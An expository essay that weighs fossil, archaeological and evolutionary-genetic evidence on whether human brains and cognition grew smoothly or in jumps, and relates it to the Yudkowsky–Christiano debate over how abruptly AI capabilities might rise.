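Shorter periods help only if there are enough skulls with good dates. Gingerich's 233 skulls average one every 14,000 years, or about 550 generations. He estimates that the typical dating error is 5 to 8% of a skull's age, or around 100,000 years in the middle of the record. That is ten times as long as a burst in this example. Du and colleagues suspect that brains really grew in bursts, because steady selection as strong as biologists measure today would have enlarged them faster than the fossils show.

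So the growth of brain volume over the whole three million years can fairly be called smooth, if that means averages over a few hundred thousand years kept rising. At a resolution of 100,000 years, the skulls fit two growth spurts separated by a long plateau somewhat better than they fit smooth growth. Present fossils can't show whether growth was smooth over tens of thousands of years. This is a serious gap for forecasters, because 10,000 years is too short to make out in the fossil record but is about as long as the whole history of farming.

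### Was human brain growth exceptional among primates?

If brains grew unusually fast in the human lineage, that lineage may be a poor guide to how easily brains improve in general. In *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis*, Miller, Barton and Nunn (2019) used data on other primates to predict human brain size from our body mass and place in the family tree. They predicted 438 cm³, but the average for the 66 fossil *Homo sapiens* skulls in their data was 1,478 cm³, or 238% more. Neanderthal brains were 201% larger than predicted, and even the smallest-brained species in the human lineage had brains at least 51% larger than predicted.

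Human brains are therefore exceptionally large for a primate of our size, but it is less clear that they grew exceptionally fast. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier reconstruction in which the absolute growth of the human brain was exceptional but its rate relative to body size was not. Using their own model of evolution towards shifting targets, they identified several shifts towards larger brains along the human lineage, as well as upward shifts in capuchin monkeys and in the aye-aye, a lemur with a large brain for its body. This model fitted better than random drift with one version of the family tree but worse with another. The prediction itself may need revising, since Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, found that brain size does not follow body size along the straight line (on logarithmic scales) that biologists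 had long assumed.

Miller and colleagues also tested whether the excess over the prediction had grown at an accelerating rate since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. They compared four models using AICc, a standard score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. Lower scores are better.

| Model of the excess in brain size | AICc | Support for the best model against this one |
|---|---|---|
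| Random drift | −14.58 | about 80 to 1 |
| Growth at a steady rate | −17.56 | about 18 to 1 |
| Accelerating change with no preferred direction | −21.93 | about 2 to 1 |
| Accelerating growth | −23.38 | |

The ratios are calculated from the differences in score. The evidence for acceleration is fairly strong, though it comes from averages for only nine species, whose reported dates and relationships could be revised. It agrees with what Püschel and colleagues found within species using a different method. Yudkowsky's argument requires only that later gains did not take exponentially longer than earlier ones, which looks right for brain volume.

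### Stone tools before and after 600,000 years ago

Archaeologists group stone tools into industries, meaning ways of working stone that recur at many sites. In rough outline, there are four.

| Industry | When it appears | What toolmakers did |
|---|---|---|
| Oldowan (Mode 1) | before 2.6 million years ago | struck sharp flakes off a stone |
| Acheulean (Mode 2) | 1.78–1.6 million | shaped large stones into handaxes |
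| Prepared-core industries (Mode 3) | between 600,000 and 200,000 | shaped a stone so that a flake of planned form would come off |
| Later Stone Age, or Upper Palaeolithic in Europe | mostly the last few tens of thousands of years | made many narrow blades and small, specialised tools |

The start dates are only those of the oldest finds so far. Flaked stones from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya are about 3.3 million years old. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates from the spacing of known sites that the Oldowan began 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago, and flaked stone tools in general 3.9 million years ago. Toolmaking seems to have continued without a break. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that people had lost the skill and reinvented it.

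Tools changed little within each industry, though. After the Acheulean appeared, toolmakers refined their handaxes somewhat, but Tattersall and colleagues see little evidence of any other new idea for a very long time. It was as if a person today used the same type of tool as an ancestor a million years ago.

*3.3 million years of stone tool complexity* (Paige and Perreault, 2024) breaks 62 ways of making tools, from 57 sites, into steps such as preparing an edge or striking off a flake. Until 1.8 million years ago, each method took two to four steps. Over the next 1.2 million years, the longest grew to seven steps. By around 600,000 years ago, some took as many as 18.

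The longest sequence therefore grew by three steps in the 1.2 million years before that date and by eleven afterwards. Even if the eleven steps were spread over all 600,000 years since then, the pace would be about seven times as fast as before.

To interpret such numbers, Paige and Perreault estimated how complex a tool can get when nobody builds on the work of earlier generations. They used the tools of chimpanzees and other primates, stones that inexperienced people had flaked in experiments, and stones flaked at random, according to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024). They concluded that tools stayed simple until about 600,000 years ago, and that the longer sequences after that date required cumulative culture, knowledge that each generation learns from the last and adds to.

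The change looks less dramatic when measured by how deeply the actions in toolmaking are nested inside one another, as when a toolmaker has to prepare a striking surface before a blow can work. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* counts four nested levels for striking off a flake in the Oldowan and six in the late Acheulean. That is a 50% increase, while the longest sequence of steps more than quadrupled. Classification also adds uncertainty. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* compares late Acheulean sites and notes that some of the apparent variety may come from research teams using different terms for similar stones.

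The step counts also compare the *longest* sequences in each period. People kept making simple tools, and a period with more surviving sites is more likely to include an unusually long sequence. The record refutes the idea that stone tools became more complex at a constant pace. But it has only 62 sequences over 3.3 million years, about one for every 53,000 years, so the rise around 600,000 years ago could have taken a few centuries or 100,000 years.

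The tools and the skulls changed at similar times. The Acheulean appeared during Gingerich's first period of brain growth, and the longer sequences appeared soon after the start of his second. Throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters also appeared during the time of *Homo heidelbergensis*. The dates are too uncertain to tell whether brains or tools changed first, and Gingerich found no simple match between his turning points and changes in behaviour. The oldest tools don't fit the pattern, since they appeared during a plateau in brain size that lasted about another million years.

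### Was there a late "human revolution"?

Yudkowsky was drawing on an old idea in archaeology when he cited the apparent leap in artefacts a few tens of thousands of years ago as a hint of a threshold. In Europe, cave paintings, carved figures, ornaments and finely made blades appear close together at about that time. Many archaeologists saw this as a "human revolution", in which people whose skeletons had long been modern became behaviourally modern too, able to plan, innovate and use symbols as living people do.

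Other archaeologists think that these behaviours accumulated gradually in Africa. On their account, pigments, ornaments, bone tools and long-distance exchange appear at different African sites over a much longer period, and the change in Europe was sudden because modern humans arrived there with these habits already developed.

Tattersall and colleagues take a position between the two. They date the modern skeleton to at least 230,000 years ago and the use of symbols to around 100,000 years ago or somewhat earlier. They propose that people already had brains capable of language before they invented it, much as the ancestors of birds had feathers long before any of them flew, and that the invention took a short time. If so, there was a revolution well before the European one, and it started with an invention that could spread from person to person. But the timing of language is a guess, because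 spoken words leave no trace.

Yudkowsky's argument from artefacts fits this record poorly. The largest known change in the complexity of stone tools happened roughly half a million years before the one he had in mind, in people who were not yet *Homo sapiens*. The modern skeleton was already well over 100,000 years old by the time of the European cave paintings. A final genetic change could have improved the brain without altering any bone, so a late threshold remains possible. But a slow build-up of knowledge followed by migration would leave similar artefacts in Europe. And counting the steps needed to make stone tools can't show when people began to paint or wear beads. It is therefore unclear whether behavioural modernity arose suddenly in the species as a whole, and the European evidence that it did is weak.

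By 2013, Yudkowsky was listing tools among the things that looked linear to him. The step counts don't fit a long steady rise with a jump at the end either, though such a history could reconcile the two remarks. The counts are four at most for the first 1.5 million years and seven for the next 1.2 million, and their steepest rise begins long before the end.

### From skulls and tools to minds

Brain volume and ability sometimes moved in different directions. Going by the averages of Tattersall and colleagues, brains have shrunk by about 11% since the late Ice Age, while humans took up farming and built cities. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols needs less brain tissue than older ways of thinking, which is possible but hard to test. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, *Homo floresiensis*, a small species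 on Flores, had sophisticated tools even though its brain was no bigger than that of an *Australopithecus*.

A cast of a fossil skull shows the brain's overall size and some of its surface, but not the sizes of its main parts, how many neurons it contained, or how they were connected. Miller and colleagues compared living primates and found that the human neocortex, the folded outer layer that many people associate with higher thought, is about as large as expected from the size of the rest of our brain. If our ancestors' thinking improved through better wiring, the improvement could have been steady or sudden without affecting brain volume.

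Stone tools have the opposite problem, because they show something that people did but not the most they could have done. Wood, hide and fibre rarely survive, so a group with clever nets and simple stone flakes would look backward to an archaeologist. A tool that took many steps to make also doesn't prove that its maker was clever, since someone who learned 17 steps from a teacher has to invent only one to reach 18. The rise after 600,000 years ago could reflect better brains, better teaching or larger groups with more people to learn from.

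Whether individual cognitive ability evolved smoothly therefore cannot be determined, and more fossils alone would not change that. Suppose a perfect record showed that brain volume grew by 100 cm³ every 300,000 years. Ability would have accelerated if each addition brought twice as much ability as the one before, or levelled off before modern humans appeared if each brought half as much, and the skulls would be the same in both cases.

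## Did the pressure on ancestral brains stay constant?

Skulls show how much brain volume grew but not how strongly selection acted on it, and Yudkowsky's 2008 argument assumed that this selection pressure was roughly constant. "Constant pressure" conflates three quantities. The first is total selection, the extent to which some individuals leave more offspring than others because of their traits. The second is the share of that selection that acts on cognition. The third is the response, the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next.

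Suppose a disease kills a third of the children in a band. Total selection is severe, but if survival depends only on immunity, none of it acts on cognition. Then a famine kills mostly the children of poor foragers. Much more of the selection now acts on cognition, but there will be no genetic response if the good foragers just had better teachers. Only the genetic response leaves a trace in fossils, and only for traits such as brain volume.

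### How much selection can a population bear?

A population can undergo only so much selection in total, because it dies out if it loses more members than it can replace. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane explained in *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957) that for a better gene variant to replace an older one, carriers of the older one have to die early or have fewer children, and a population can survive only so many of these losses in each generation.

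A simplified calculation shows how this limits the pace. Let p be the share of the population that carries the new variant and s its advantage. Each generation, selection removes about s(1 − p) of the population, and p rises by about s × p(1 − p). The loss per unit of progress is therefore 1/p, whatever the size of s. Adding this up from the starting share p₀ until everyone has the variant gives

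cost of one replacement = ln(1/p₀)

in multiples of the population size. If one individual in 10,000 has the variant at the start, the cost is 9.2 times the population. A population that can spare a tenth of its members per generation would then need 92 generations for each replacement. Three million years is 120,000 generations of 25 years, which leaves room for about 1,300 replacements, shared among every organ in the body.

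The calculation assumes that each replacement requires separate deaths. In a species that reproduces sexually, an individual can inherit poor variants of many genes, and its death removes all of those copies from the population at once. *On Non-Random Mating, Adaptive Evolution, and Information Theory* credits the physicist David MacKay with showing that recombination lets selection gain information faster than it can without sex.

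In an invented example, a population of 1,000 has 10,000 sites in its genome, each with a good and a bad version. Every individual starts with a random mix, so the average is 5,000 good versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Only the better half reproduce, and they average about 40 more good versions than the whole population. Their offspring inherit this gain with or without sex. But without sex (and ignoring new mutations), selection can only make existing genomes more common. After ten rounds of halving, everyone is a copy of the best original, which had about 5,160 good versions, and improvement stops. With sex, each generation shuffles the survivors' genes into new combinations. After ten rounds the average is about 5,300 and still rising.

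Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a more general limit. They measure information in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, so reliably specifying one of DNA's four letters at a site takes two bits. Selection adds information to the extent that it makes the outcome differ from what mutation and chance would have produced by themselves. The limit is

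information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

N is the population size, and C measures how unequal individuals' expected numbers of offspring are. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 if selection affects the choice of both parents.

Some earlier theories set a much tighter limit, holding that the gain could not exceed C. Hledík and colleagues found that those theories describe selection at its least efficient. If everyone who lacks a new variant fails to reproduce, the variant takes over in a single generation, but the gain is only one bit per unit of C. Weak selection can gain up to N bits per unit of C, because less of its effect goes into speeding the variant along a path that doesn't affect the final result. This kind of selection is well suited to traits that depend on many genes of small effect.

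With 10,000 individuals and a modest C of 0.03, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, a million generations could accumulate a tenth of the information the human genome can hold. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this much accumulated, because some selection was probably strong and some of it later reversed. Over the 120,000 generations since *Australopithecus afarensis*, the limit would be 72 million bits.

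Nobody knows how many bits a better brain requires, so we can infer little about the history of brains from this ceiling. The ceiling also applies to the whole genome, so the share of selection acting on cognition could have risen tenfold, while the share acting on teeth or immunity fell, without changing the total.

Strong selection can also produce no change. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population in which selection favoured the better version at each of 1,000 genetic sites. The population improved until new harmful mutations cancelled the gains. After that, selection continued at full strength but only preserved the earlier improvements. Some of the selection pressure on ancestral intelligence may likewise have maintained it without increasing it.

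### What the average rate of growth requires

Running the breeders' equation, R = h² × S, backwards gives the selection that a known response requires. The skulls give an average response of 0.0075 cm³ per generation. Suppose that offspring inherited half of the variation and that the standard deviation was 130 cm³, close to the spread among people today. Then

S = R / h² = 0.0075 / 0.5 = 0.015 cm³

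0.015 / 130 ≈ 0.0001 standard deviations

The individuals who reproduced therefore needed brains larger than average by about the volume of a grain of rice. That would have happened if one person in every 7,000 had no children and that person always came from the smaller-brained half. The inputs are only assumptions for our ancestors, but halving the heritability would only double the required difference in brain size, which would still be tiny.

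An average this small is compatible with almost any history of pressure. Under the same assumptions, each of the hypothetical histories below adds about 900 cm³ of brain volume in 120,000 generations.

| History | Selection on brain volume (standard deviations per generation) |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0.000115 throughout |
| Rising | climbs steadily from 0 to 0.00023 |
| Rare bursts | 0.1 in 138 generations, none in the rest |
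| Nearly balanced | 0.1 throughout, for larger brains in 50.06% of generations and smaller ones in the rest |

In the third history, selection acts on brain volume for a total of only about 3,500 years. In the last history, selection is strong in every generation, but it favours smaller brains nearly half the time, perhaps because food was short and large brains use a lot of energy. Fossil dates are far too coarse to distinguish the last history from the first.

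Among 10,000 breeding individuals, chance differences in who reproduced would typically shift average brain volume by about 0.9 cm³ per generation, over a hundred times the required response. Most of these shifts would cancel out, but if genetic variation stayed constant, they would still leave a typical net change of about 300 cm³ after 120,000 generations. Chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an increase of 900 cm³, and Du and colleagues also found that a growth trend fits the skulls much better than random drift. Selection of some kind therefore probably caused most of the increase.

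The equation supports Yudkowsky in one respect. If differences in brain size between individuals grew in proportion to the average, a constant selection differential, measured in standard deviations, would produce a constant percentage growth rate, as in Gingerich's fitted line. Constant pressure therefore fits the fossils, although many other histories of selection pressure would also fit them.

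### Models of what made brains grow

Another way to study the pressure is to ask which conditions would produce a human-sized brain. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) models females who divide their energy at each age between the brain, reproductive tissue and the rest of the body. A brain takes a lot of energy to grow and run, but it lets its owner learn skills that bring in energy. A female may use these skills alone against nature (by foraging, for example), with a partner against nature, alone against a single rival, or with a partner against another pair. González-Forero and Gardner took the main energy requirements from measurements, then searched through the possible mixes of these four challenges.

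The best match to modern humans was a mix of 60% individual challenges from nature, 30% cooperation and 10% competition between groups, with practically no competition between individuals. This mix produced an adult brain of 1.28 kg, compared with the observed 1.31 kg. The challenges from nature enlarged the brain. Cooperation made it smaller, because individuals could rely on a partner's skills and grow less brain tissue themselves.

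These results count against the popular idea of a social arms race, in which rivals drive one another to become cleverer. In the model, competition between individuals led to large brains on bodies that were too small, or to no investment in brains at all. Competition between groups could set off an arms race if both competition and cooperation were fairly common, but brain size then cycled or collapsed. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) explains why competition brings such poor returns. When rivals also become more skilled, each gain in skill brings in less extra energy, whereas roots don't become tougher as people get better at digging them up.

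The pressure in these reconstructions is far from constant. The share of challenges from nature tends to rise from earlier to later species of *Homo*. In the model, human-sized brains also require that extra skill keeps bringing benefits as it accumulates, and the model matches the later, larger-brained species only if this condition begins between *Homo erectus* and *Homo heidelbergensis*. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that cumulative culture could have caused this change by giving young people more to learn. But McElreath points out that they did not model culture, and that some of the predicted sizes are sensitive to details such as how skill translates into reproduction. The mixes of challenges also come from fitting the model to the brain and body sizes it is meant to explain, so a close match is weaker evidence than it looks.

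Comparisons between living primates don't settle the matter. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2023) found a downward shift in the brain-size trend among leaf-eaters, and estimated that doubling a species' group size would reduce its brain size by 2.7% over the time covered by the family tree. *Why big brains?* reports consistent links between brain size and diet, but also links with two measures of social life. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* describes the support for ecological causes in humans as relatively weak and gives population density more weight than climate or parasites. A correlation between brain size and density would not show which came first, since larger brains may have allowed denser populations.

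A later version of the model raises the possibility that selection never acted directly on the brain. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, tracked the simulated population over time instead of calculating only the endpoint of its evolution. The average brain grew from about 0.6 kg to 1.3 kg, but the only trait under direct selection was the number of ovarian follicles ready to release an egg, which determined fertility. Brains grew because genetic changes that enlarged the brain also tended to increase the number of follicles later in life.

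This is less surprising than it sounds because the result follows from the model's set-up, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) acknowledge in *Why did the human brain size evolve?*. The model holds survival constant and makes fertility depend directly only on follicles. The brain can still matter indirectly, by supplying the skills that bring in the energy for growth, and many people would call that selection for a better brain. Still, the model shows that brains can reach human size without any additional reward for intelligence, such as a better chance of surviving.

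In the simulation, the direct and indirect effects on reproduction, taken together, typically favoured larger brains at first but were slightly against them by the time brains reached modern size. The pressure thus faded and then reversed during a single expansion, while the genetic links between traits determined the directions in which the population could evolve.

González-Forero also cites an earlier study that concluded the opposite, that direct selection on brain size must have driven its growth from *Australopithecus afarensis* to *Homo sapiens*. That study assumed that selection on other traits was irrelevant and that genetic correlations stayed the same for millions of years. González-Forero avoids both assumptions but makes others, including that individuals reproduce by cloning and that mutations are rare and tiny.

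The model fits the fossils unevenly. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles found that the simulated path to *Homo sapiens* matches the record fairly well if each step lasts 11,500 years, a figure they chose for illustration. The simulated Neanderthals reach their full brain size much too early, and brain mass on the path to *Homo habilis* swings implausibly between 400 g and almost 1,000 g. Of the model's 26 parameters, 12 come from measurements, and the researchers chose or fitted most of the others. They call the model's answer "relatively uncertain" and propose testing it against rival models, which is now practical because a run takes about four minutes instead of several days. Even a better fit could not show how ability evolved, because the model's assumptions already make adult skill proportional to brain mass.

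### Cleverer rivals and mates

The model cannot test the effect of choosing mates, because every individual in it is a female who reproduces by cloning. Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on the 2008 debate, repeatedly raised this effect against Yudkowsky. He argued that brains had long helped to make new brains, because people use their brains to choose the parents of the next generation. Another reader raised a similar objection about rivals, arguing that as our ancestors became more intelligent, other people became a more important part of each person's environment, which made intelligence more useful and strengthened selection for it.

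Yudkowsky answered Tyler with a caricature of a cavewoman who falls in love with a man because she foresees that a slight mutation in his visual cortex, useless in itself, will open the way to useful mutations later. He thought only foresight like this would change how evolution searches. In his view, real mate choice "just applies greater selection pressure to particular characteristics", and can make evolution even more stupid by favouring traits that are no use for anything else.

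He was right about the search process, because a choosy mate can only pick from the partners that mutation and recombination have already produced. She also may not be choosing for intelligence. As one commenter noted, people also pick partners who are funny or seem faithful.

But Yudkowsky also grants in his answer that mate choice adds pressure, which undermines his premise that the pressure was constant. On Gingerich's fitted line, brains grew about 2.3 times as fast in cubic centimetres at the end of the three million years as in the first million. If pressure rose tenfold over the same period, each unit of pressure produced less than a quarter as much growth by the end. The percentage growth rate was constant, so any rise in pressure would mean less percentage growth per unit of pressure.

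Tyler's objection doesn't show that the pressure rose, or by how much. Mate choice leaves no fossils, and it may favor singing or good looks as easily as reasoning, so we don't know whether it selected for *general* intelligence. Rivalry also has the problem McElreath described, although competition for mates may not work the same way as competition for food.

By 2013 Yudkowsky agreed that selection on brains had almost certainly intensified, but it is still disputed whether it intensified enough to hide a steep fall in returns. The breeders' equation suggests that it could have. If each unit of selection produced only a hundredth as much growth at the end as at the start, selection could have kept growth in cubic centimetres steady by rising from 0.0001 standard deviations to 0.01. Parents would then have had brains only 1.3 cm³ larger than the average.

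## Was evolution selecting for general intelligence before humans?

Selection can be strong and steady without favouring the abilities that forecasters care about, and an influential reply to the argument from human evolution starts from this point. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample, because their brains are very similar to ours but they have not transformed the world. Christiano therefore had to explain why AI need not repeat the human leap.

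His explanation is that making technology, doing science and passing on knowledge contribute little to a chimpanzee's survival, so evolution selected chimpanzees mostly for other traits. Those traits overlapped somewhat with the abilities needed for technology and science, or evolution would never have produced humans. But the overlap was small enough that simple changes to a chimpanzee might greatly improve these abilities without being strongly selected for.

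Selection pressures then changed. As an animal and its surroundings change, an ability that was nearly useless can quickly become valuable. Selection starts to favour improvements to that ability, and many easy ones remain because there was little selection for it before. Selection could not have favoured them earlier in anticipation, because it favours traits that help now, not traits that will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, while much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups. Someone who teaches a skill to the next generation may gain almost nothing from it personally.

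AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems all along. If a simple change would make an AI much more useful, they have a reason to look for it now. Christiano concedes that abrupt shifts of this kind often happen within a single training run, but he doesn't expect them across the whole field. He therefore expects the usefulness of AI to grow fairly steadily, even if features that nobody is working on change abruptly. As the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano's forecast, though continuous, is still much faster in calendar time than any mainstream view.

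Christiano also set a limit on how far the human case should change anyone's mind. Let q be the probability that his story about selection is true if intelligence is an ordinary technology. The story predicts a large gap between chimpanzees and humans, so an ordinary technology would produce that gap with probability at least q. Seeing the gap can therefore multiply the odds that intelligence is unusually prone to jumps by at most 1/q. Someone who starts at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) and sets q at one half should end no higher than 2 to 9, or 18%. With q at one in ten, the limit is 10 to 9, or 53%. The argument is therefore weaker if the story is less plausible, and Yudkowsky later objected that theories which explain away the few awkward data points often don't deserve a high prior.

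### A jump in one trait and not in fitness

An invented example shows how a trait can increase suddenly without a sudden increase in fitness. A species of ape has two heritable abilities, foraging and copying what others do. In each period, selection raises whichever ability currently adds more to reproductive success by 10 points. Improvements in foraging add less as the apes run out of food they have not yet learned to find, and improvements in copying add more as groups grow. Until selection starts to favor copying, copying rises by only 0.1 points per period as a by-product of better foraging, and this is too little to affect fitness. The apes start with 50 points of foraging, 1 of copying and 100 of fitness.

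| Period | Fitness from 10 more points of foraging | Fitness from 10 more points of copying | Foraging | Copying | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 60 | 1.1 | 108 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 70 | 1.2 | 115 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 80 | 1.3 | 121 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 90 | 1.4 | 126 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 90 | 11.4 | 131 |
| 6 | 3 | 6 | 90 | 21.4 | 137 |
| 7 | 2 | 7 | 90 | 31.4 | 144 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 90 | 41.4 | 152 |

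Fitness rises smoothly, by 5 points just before the switch and 5 points just after it. Copying ability barely improves for four periods, then rises sharply. It gains as much in period 5 as it would have in a hundred periods at its earlier rate, so extrapolating from the first four periods would have badly underestimated it. Fitness stays smooth because selection changes target at the point where improving either ability adds about the same amount of fitness.

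If breeders instead select the same apes for copying from the start, copying rises in a straight line, to 41 points by period 4 and 81 by period 8, with no leap. Christiano expects AI to look more like this.

The breeders get that straight line only if copying can improve at any level of foraging. But copying may be unable to improve until foraging, which also exercises memory and planning, reaches 90 points. In that case the breeders have to raise foraging first, and copying still takes off in period 5. Natural selection produces the same table in either case, so we can't tell from the history of the apes which one the breeders would face. Much of the dispute over Christiano's argument is about which case applies to real minds.

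### Was there a leap in fitness?

AI Impacts makes a similar objection to the argument from human evolution. It says evolution optimised for short-term physical and social success. On that measure, it finds it quite unclear that humans outdid their earlier relatives by an unusual margin, compared with the margin by which those relatives outdid simpler animals. Population figures give this some support. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, put the number of people alive before farming at under 10 million. That is a fairly large population for a large ape, but it would have given little reason at the time to expect humans to dominate the world.

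AI Impacts argues that if selection had favoured humanlike success, it should have been possible to get humanlike but somewhat less capable agents with chimpanzee-sized brains. We can partly check this implication of the objection by looking at *Homo floresiensis*, which comes fairly close, with its small brain and sophisticated tools. But it may have descended from ancestors with larger brains, and good stone tools are much less advanced than writing or farming.

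AI Impacts also considers a variant of the argument in which brain size itself made the difference, so that AI would improve disproportionately with more hardware. AI Impacts answers, much as Christiano does, that if extra hardware were a cheap way to get outsized gains, developers would have been using a lot of it long before AI reached human level. Progress would jump only if the opportunity appeared suddenly.

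The group calls the argument weak, but would take it more seriously if individual humans turned out to be radically better than apes on particular cognitive measures, and if evolution had plausibly favoured those abilities, perhaps indirectly.

### The same premise, the opposite conclusion

Yudkowsky accepts that evolution was not selecting for general intelligence, but he draws the opposite lesson. In a written exchange with Christiano in September 2021, he said that selection had favoured brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other people. Although selection had never favoured skill at reactor design, those brains turned out to be general enough to build nuclear power plants, with some help from later inventions that required no new biology. He concludes that a fairly small number of genes, added to an animal adapted to a chimpanzee's problems, must have made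 a huge range of other problems solvable together.

If a search can find such a change without aiming for it, a search that aims for it might find it sooner, and the resulting abilities might also broaden suddenly. Christiano and Yudkowsky can thus agree that small changes to a chimpanzee-like mind brought enormous gains. But Christiano expects developers to make such gains gradually, as they become available, while Yudkowsky thinks the largest gains come all at once, because a mind either has the machinery that generalises widely or it doesn't.

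Shulman and Bostrom's estimates suggest that very little of evolution's search went into human minds. The animals alive at any one time have about 10²⁵ neurons in total, while the human population before farming had fewer than 10¹⁸, less than a ten-millionth as many. Even where intelligence helps, a better brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature, so selection may still work against it. In a very dangerous environment, few animals live long enough to benefit from learning. Much selection also goes into contests unrelated to thinking, such as the one between parasites and immune systems.

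Shulman and Bostrom also estimated the computing power needed to rerun a billion years of nervous-system evolution within a year. They arrived at between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of the time managed about 10¹⁶. Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste, for example by setting a smooth series of ever harder intelligence tests. Shulman and Bostrom did not know how much this would reduce the computation, and thought 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude were all possible. A reduction of 5 would leave the task hopeless by 2012 standards, while 25 would bring at least the lower part of the range within reach. However, this calculation addresses whether AI is feasible, not how suddenly it would improve, because even a very efficient search for better minds could improve them gradually.

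Yudkowsky's main objection to Christiano's argument was that it treats smooth progress as the default without defending that assumption. Christiano points out that evolution was doing something different, but Yudkowsky thought this would show only that AI's curve *might* have another shape. Yudkowsky also denied that something with 95% of the technology usually has even 10% of the effect. By his rough estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of our brain design but nowhere near 10% of our impact. He also said that no one released a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that contained nearly all the same ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions.

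His examples are vivid, but he picked them, and Bitcoin is famous partly because it was unusual. He also conceded more than his tone suggests, agreeing that the curve of generality should look at least somewhat different when people are optimising for generality, and that the AI systems of the time already had wide but shallow abilities. He thought it very plausible that AI would first become general in a form less sophisticated than a chimpanzee's brain. But he rejected the further claim that such a system would then make the world richer for years before anyone built something much stronger.

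Christiano replied that big, easy gains are common where few people have worked and rare at the frontier of a well-funded field, because others have already found them. He argued that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, rose rapidly because a large laboratory had put its resources into a field where a single programmer could previously hold the record. This resembles a change in what evolution selects for, with money in place of reproductive success. Christiano expected powerful AI to come from an industry that had already invested heavily, which would leave less room for a similar jump.

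So his argument allows for jumps in AI under certain conditions. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sharp takeoff very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. In both cases, people suddenly put effort into an area where easy gains have accumulated. Whether we can rely on his argument to rule out surprises therefore depends on how evenly the industry spreads its effort, as well as on its desire for useful products.

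### Why don't other animals have more culture?

Ngo split Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether any simple changes to chimpanzees, or to other animals, would make them much better at accumulating culture. The second is whether humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs. He chose culture over science because all intellectual work builds on what other people know, and because the beginnings of culture are easier to picture than those of science. He gave a 50% chance that the answer to the first question is yes, and a 30% chance for the second.

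Ngo's question about chimpanzees confused some readers, because a simple change with dramatic effects seems to support Yudkowsky's view. Ngo explained that he was asking whether the leap came from the odd path that evolution took or from the nature of minds. By a "simple" change he meant one that perhaps 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for early culture could produce. If such changes were available all along, a search for culture would have found them gradually, but otherwise even a search aimed at culture would have led to a steep rise.

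Christiano's argument works only if the answer to both questions is yes. If the answers were independent, the chance of that would be 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%. One reader therefore asked why Ngo hadn't moved much further towards Yudkowsky. Ngo replied that the argument covers only a small part of what matters for takeoff, and that each further layer of analysis adds another chance of asking the wrong question. He also thought the two answers were closely linked, since clever enough developers might find a gradual path even through a difficult landscape.

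He then compared three explanations for why no other species has advanced culture, and gave a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Explanation | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use without near-human general and social skills | 40% | usefulness may rise abruptly once those skills are in place |
| Culture would be useful, but selection does not favour it directly | 45% | progress may be steadier if developers aim at the right abilities |
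| Culture is too complex to evolve without those skills | 15% | developers may add it quickly once they have the other skills |

The idea that culture is useless below a threshold rests partly on how copying errors accumulate as a skill passes from one learner to the next. Raising copying accuracy from 90% to 95% doubles the average length of the chain over which a skill survives, so a modest improvement in memory or attention could make culture far more valuable. A reader objected that the number of skills a group can keep may grow gradually, because skills differ in difficulty. As copying improves, catching a fish might become teachable long before building a house does. Ngo agreed that the argument isn't conclusive, but thought copying accuracy would matter more where some skills depend on others.

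Culture may have been useful but hard to select for because it takes more than one participant. A mutation that helps an animal speak is useless if nobody listens. Listeners also have to worry about lies, and an honest speaker may get nothing in return. Yet altruism faces similar obstacles and exists in chimpanzees and other animals. It may have started among relatives and then spread, and the biologist Kevin Laland has proposed that language did the same. If altruism could overcome these obstacles, it is hard to see why early culture could not, since it should have been even more useful. Ngo still gave this explanation the most weight, because he found it plausible that strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills in a few thousand years, which is only a hundred or so generations. Nobody has tried this, so the best evidence for Christiano's side is a thought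 experiment.

It is even harder to judge whether culture was too complex for other species. Human infants learn language very easily, and this ability may rest on general skills that had already evolved for other reasons. Nested sentence structure could be a complicated new adaptation, or it could follow from how our ancestors already thought.

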